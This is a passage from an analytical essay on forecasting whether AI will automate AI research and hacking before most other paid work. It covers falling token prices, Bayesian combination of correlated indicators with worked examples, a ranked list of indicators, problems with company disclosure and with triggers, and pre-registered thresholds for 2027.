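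List prices include profit margins, which can shrink without any technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this effect by looking separately at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the chips because any company can run them. For the science questions, they estimated that better algorithms lowered prices about 3.2-fold per year, cheaper hardware 1.4-fold and competition 1.2-fold. For contest mathematics, competition contributed about 2.5-fold. The split is approximate because closed models may also have improved faster for technical reasons.

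Developers can also spend more on training to save on running costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the computation per answer to a tenth takes 10 to 100 times as much computation in training. That pays off for a model with millions of users, but hardly for one a company runs for a few research projects. Prices could therefore fall faster for common office tasks than for rare, difficult ones.

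Average token prices are even harder to interpret. Roytburg reports that the price US businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68. Part of that fall came from price cuts and part from customers switching to cheaper models. If frontier models cost $2 and other models $0.20, the drop in frontier models' share of usage from 53 to 45 percent would lower the average by 12 percent without any change in prices. Phillips (2026) adds in *The AI boom has a new complication* that long agent sessions also lower the average, because they reuse a lot of stored text, for which providers charge much less.

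Providers may also be selling below cost. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell during 2026 while the rental price of AI chips rose, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices to win customers from each other. If investors are covering part of the cost, prices could rise again, and some jobs that AI does cheaply today would become too expensive for it to do.

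Outsiders know least about the costs that matter most for judging whether AI research and hacking ability are advancing first. When an AI company's own researchers use a model, the company pays for chips and electricity rather than the list price, and an unreleased model has no list price. When chips are scarce, internal use also costs the company revenue, because it could have sold that chip time to customers.

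### Which measurement to follow

Running costs are weak evidence about which abilities AI acquires first, because they affect when people use an ability rather than when AI has it. Falling token prices are especially weak evidence, since they make AI hacking, research and office work cheaper at the same time. Costs are more useful for ruling out broad automation. If getting an accepted piece of office work from AI still costs more than a person would charge, businesses have little reason to hand such work over to AI on a large scale, however well it does on tests.

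Researchers should track the cost of AI per accepted job as a fraction of what a qualified person charges for the same job. The cost should include failed attempts and the time spent checking the work, and researchers should measure it again on new jobs with each generation of models. They would need separate figures for AI research, hacking and several unrelated office occupations. For research without a clear pass or fail, they could compare how much improvement the same budget buys from AI and from people.

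If the fraction were 0.1 for AI research and 1.5 for accounting and design, narrow use would have a real economic lead. If it were well below 1 for all three, cost would no longer explain why businesses were slow to automate.

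## Combining the signals into one judgement

None of these measurements can settle by itself whether AI will automate AI research and hacking before most other paid work. Counting how many point each way doesn't work either, because some barely bear on the question and several largely repeat one another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives each observation its own weight:

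*new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under narrow-first ÷ chance of it under broad-first)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If fast growth in hacking ability is three times as likely in a narrow-first world as in a broad-first one, the ratio is 3, and observing it triples the odds of narrow-first. An observation equally likely in both worlds does not change the odds, however dramatic it is.

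A reader can apply the rule in five steps:

1. Write down the odds of the two orders before looking at the data.
2. Note the date that each figure describes, which may be months before its publication.
3. Estimate a likelihood ratio for each indicator.
4. Group the indicators that share a cause, and give each group a single ratio.
5. Multiply the starting odds by the ratios of all the groups.

Results on AI research and hacking tend to be more recent than results on economy-wide automation. The latest Remote Labor Index scores, for example, are about five months older than AISI's results on its hardest simulated network, and the best automation rate has probably risen since. Comparing the two therefore favors the conclusion that hacking is advancing ahead of automation, even if both advanced together.

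### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a reader starts from even odds and judges that acceleration inside AI companies favors narrow-first by 3 to 1, growth in hacking ability by 3 to 1, and software time horizons by 2 to 1. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 18 to 1, or a probability of 95 percent.

Treating the three signals as independent evidence would make the judgement far too confident, because all three partly reflect the same gain in coding. An AI that programs better also finds more security flaws, completes longer software tasks and gives its developers more help. Such measures have moved together before. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon also began to grow faster in 2024, a few months after the capability index did.

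To see how much a shared cause matters, suppose that a rapid gain in coding has an 80 percent chance of happening in a narrow-first world and a 20 percent chance in a broad-first one. If it happens, each of the three signals has a 90 percent chance of appearing. If it doesn't, company acceleration and hacking growth each have a 10 percent chance and long software horizons a 25 percent chance. Taken one at a time, the signals then have ratios of about 3, 3 and 2, as before. Taken together, their ratio is

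*(0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25) ≈ 4*

More signals of the same kind could not raise the ratio above 4, because even certainty about the coding gain would give only 0.8 ÷ 0.2. The ratio could be higher if hacking ability were also growing for reasons unrelated to coding.

The reader then judges the fast growth on tests of paid work to be twice as likely under broad-first as under the alternative. That halves the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

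| Assumption | Final odds for narrow-first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The three signals are independent | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The three signals are worth only 3 to 1 together | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Company acceleration is left out | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Paid-work growth favors broad-first by 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Paid-work growth is left out | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The starting odds are 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
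| The starting odds are 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Treating the three signals as independent changes the result most. Leaving out company acceleration hardly changes it, because the other two signals already reflect most of the coding gain. Finding out whether hacking and programming are improving for separate reasons is therefore more useful than finding out whether Anthropic's acceleration is nearer 1.4 or 1.9.

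If people's starting odds differ enough, the difference could matter as much as the shared cause. Kokotajlo's probability of a software-only singularity within three years implies odds at least four times as high as Erdil's. Those probabilities depend on timing as well as on which development comes first, so neither can be used directly as the starting odds here.

The example also leaves out a third possibility, that both abilities arrive together. Suppose the reader gives all three equal weight at first. If the abilities arrive together, the coding signals are as likely as they are under narrow-first, and fast growth on paid work is as likely as it is under broad-first.

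| | Narrow-first | Broad-first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding signals | × 4 | × 1 | × 4 |
| Growth on paid work | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Final weight | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Probability | 29% | 14% | 57% |

Narrow-first is still twice as likely as broad-first, but it is no longer the most likely outcome. Anyone who quotes odds between only two of the possibilities should say that they are leaving others out.

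### Which indicators deserve most weight

A good indicator helps show whether AI research and hacking ability are advancing ahead of economy-wide automation, changes early, and is hard to distort. The ranking below prioritises the first of these qualities, but places an indicator lower if it would change only a year or more after AI gained the ability.

| Rank | Indicator | Separates the orders | Moves | Hard to distort | Main reason |
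|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth in time horizons on equally messy tasks inside and outside AI research | Well | Early | Fairly | It compares like with like, but hardly anyone measures it |
| 2 | Tests of open-ended AI research without people | Well | Early | Fairly | Unpublished questions prevent copying, but samples are tiny |
| 3 | Remote Labor Index | Well | Early | Fairly | People judge whole projects, but the setup affects the scores |
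| 4 | Automation and acceleration inside AI companies | Moderately | Early | No | It is closest to the event itself, but companies control the data |
| 5 | Hacking tests | Moderately | Early | Fairly | High scores also fit both-together, and the networks lack defenders |
| 6 | Productivity by industry | Well | Late | Yes | Gains in many industries would be hard to explain otherwise |
| 7 | Employment by occupation | Moderately | Late | Yes | The breadth of losses helps, but they have many other possible causes |
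| 8 | Software time horizons | Weakly | Early | No | Every order predicts growth, and companies train on similar tasks |
| 9 | Uplift | Weakly | Early | No | The same tools also help programmers outside AI companies |
| 10 | Cost per accepted job | Weakly | Early | Fairly | A high cost rules out broad use but not broad ability |
| 11 | Labor share | Weakly | Late | Yes | Chip profits lower it without replacing anyone |

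Toner and colleagues rated indicators at a July 2025 workshop that included people from AI companies, government and universities. They marked three as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of task AI can complete, the pace of improvement in training methods, and researchers' own impressions. They were asking how far AI has automated AI research. Software tasks are more relevant to that question than to whether AI research and hacking are advancing ahead of economy-wide automation. Their high rating for impressions is harder to accept, because programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

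### More tests where tests are easy to build

Researchers have built far more tests of programming than of running a project or dealing with a difficult client. Toner and colleagues say messy tasks are drastically underrepresented in AI evaluations, and they knew of no benchmarks for the two most advanced parts of AI research, having ideas and setting strategy. Ten programming tests and one test of office work are not eleven independent observations, so a reader should use one ratio for each kind of work, however many tests it has. A reader should also treat a missing test as missing evidence, not a sign that AI cannot do the work.

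Cotra's forecasts show the same problem on a small scale. In January 2026 Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80 percent chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the scores as of mid-August. AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics, with perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. It was roughly on track in logistics, where Cotra knew of no AI that had organized a wedding for 100 guests and wasn't sure whether one could organize a child's birthday party. Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but noted that they were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI.

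Tests in real settings can correct some of this bias. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI can do in use, because they favor tasks that are precise, automatically graded, short and run on small budgets. They had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in the App Store, and it needed help only once. They also started CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who plan to run such tests regularly. One app is only an anecdote, but a series of unrelated real tasks would fill a serious gap in the evidence.

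### What companies choose to publish

When a company publishes an impressive figure, the likelihood ratio has to compare the chances that the company would publish such a figure under each hypothesis. Suppose dramatic acceleration has a 60 percent chance under narrow-first and a 20 percent chance under broad-first, a ratio of 3 to 1. The company announces acceleration whenever it occurs. When it doesn't occur, the company still finds some impressive number to announce half the time, because it has many to choose from. The chance of an announcement is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent under narrow-first and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent under broad-first, so the ratio is only about 1.3 to 1.

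Companies may also understate their progress. In Mogensen and Stockton, *Beyond benchmarks*, an article based on an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Cotra worries that a leading company could hide its real lead by releasing models only slightly better than its competitors'. Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, so that they can't choose when to reveal them.

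Cotra also proposes tracking the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. This is a better measure than the share of code that AI writes, because a company where AI writes 90 percent of the code and people check all of it still depends on people at every step. Measuring how much authority AI has over larger decisions would be even more informative.

Such figures are hard to get without exposing trade secrets. A third party could publish an industry average, but with so few leading companies, people could guess each company's numbers. A government agency could collect the data in confidence, but Cotra doubts that a small staff could interpret them fast enough or raise the alarm credibly. Toner and colleagues add that strict disclosure laws might make companies more guarded in their existing informal conversations with officials. Outside assessments such as METR's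 are probably the best available compromise, even with heavy redactions.

### When an indicator becomes a trigger

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed two warning signs in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. The first was software progress in less than 18 months that would have taken three years at the 2020 to 2023 pace. The second, meant to catch a sudden jump, was AI completing a wide range of difficult AI research tasks without help. Companies would pause at either sign unless they had safeguards in place. An indicator can become less reliable once a rule like this depends on it.

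Anthropic's later threshold resembles the first sign. The argument over whether a private estimate of 1.97 should count as "less than twofold" shows why such a threshold is difficult to apply. A company near a threshold has a reason to choose the baseline, tests and rounding that keep it below. Using two very different signs helps because a company can adjust an index more easily than it can hide an AI that does research on its own.

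A trigger can also measure too little. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company that followed a limit on pretraining loss alone could therefore keep making its models better at AI research.

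Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and how computing power is divided. The company expects these numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. A fall in AI's share of research might then reflect the agreement rather than a loss of ability. Once a rule depends on an indicator, a reader should give it less weight by moving its ratio toward 1 to 1, and rely more on measures that no rule depends on, such as the Remote Labor Index.

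### What people with rival views agree would count

Likelihood ratios are more credible if people who disagree about AI accept them in advance. The best-known attempt to find agreement between opposing camps is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Three *AI 2027* authors wrote it with two from *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. The article grew out of the July 2025 workshop, where a group that included one author from each side spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Both sides thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

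Both sides expect saturated benchmarks and botched flight bookings, so neither result is good evidence for either side. The two views don't correspond exactly to the two orders, because *AI as Normal Technology* expects slow change everywhere rather than broad automation first. But the same reasoning applies to the orders, so a surprising result helps tell them apart only if it was more likely under one than the other.

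Cotra and Narayanan (2025), in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, did find observations that would change a mind. Narayanan thinks AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organizations, which limits how fast it can spread. Three results would count strongly against that view:

- an AI that learned a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory
- a general assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough for Narayanan to use it
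- AI inside AI companies rising to the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

The laboratory result matters most for judging whether AI research and hacking ability will advance ahead of economy-wide automation or alongside it. If skills learned on code and simulations transfer easily to other work, that is evidence for the two advancing together, because AI that automates AI research should soon be able to do most office jobs too. If the skills transfer poorly, AI could automate AI research and still lack the data to do much else, a possibility that Toner and colleagues also describe.

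New data may still change few minds. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away contrary evidence. When AI struggled with a mouse and keyboard, one side blamed limited intelligence and the other blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 people with opposed views of AI's danger spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would bring their views closer. One of the best questions was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. However, they disagreed about catastrophe by 2100, and it should become clear much sooner which kinds of work are automated first.

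### Thresholds for the next twelve months

The table lists results by December 2027 that should change a reader's judgement. The cutoffs are judgement calls, but fixing them now prevents a reader from adjusting them to fit the results. Most of the cutoffs are concrete outcomes rather than points on an index because no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026).

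| Source to check | Toward narrow-first | Toward broad-first |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Best rate still below 40 percent | Best rate above 80 percent, and similar on new projects |
| A larger repeat of Kirgis and colleagues' test with unpublished papers | Experts would accept at least half of the AI's papers | Experts would still reject nearly all of them |
| Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method | AI matches the human method's full gain without having seen it | AI achieves less than half the gain |
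| A repeat of METR's comparison of fields | Horizons for computer use take at least 1.5 times as long to double as those for software | They double faster than those for software |
| AISI's networks, once they have active defenders | AI keeps control in most attempts | Defenders remove it in nearly all attempts |
| Quarterly company figures or outside assessments | At two companies, AI mostly writes and mostly reviews over half of code changes | People still review most changes |
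| CRUX and similar real-world tests | None, since all sides expect some failures for years | AI reliably organizes large events and does similar jobs without help |
| ADP payroll records | None, since calm figures also fit both-together | Experienced workers' employment falls at least 5 percent behind that in less exposed jobs, in three unrelated occupations |

The rows have to be read together. If experts accept the AI's papers and AI scores above 80 percent on the Remote Labor Index, the abilities have arrived at about the same time. If AI fails both tests, neither has arrived and the order is still unknown. The rows on AI research and company code share a cause, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

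It also helps to write down beforehand how far each possible result would move the estimate, and how far its absence would. The current probability must equal the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a reader gives narrow-first a 67 percent chance, and sees a 30 percent chance of a result that would raise that to 85 percent. If the result doesn't appear, the estimate must fall to (0.67 − 0.3 × 0.85) ÷ 0.7, or about 59 percent.
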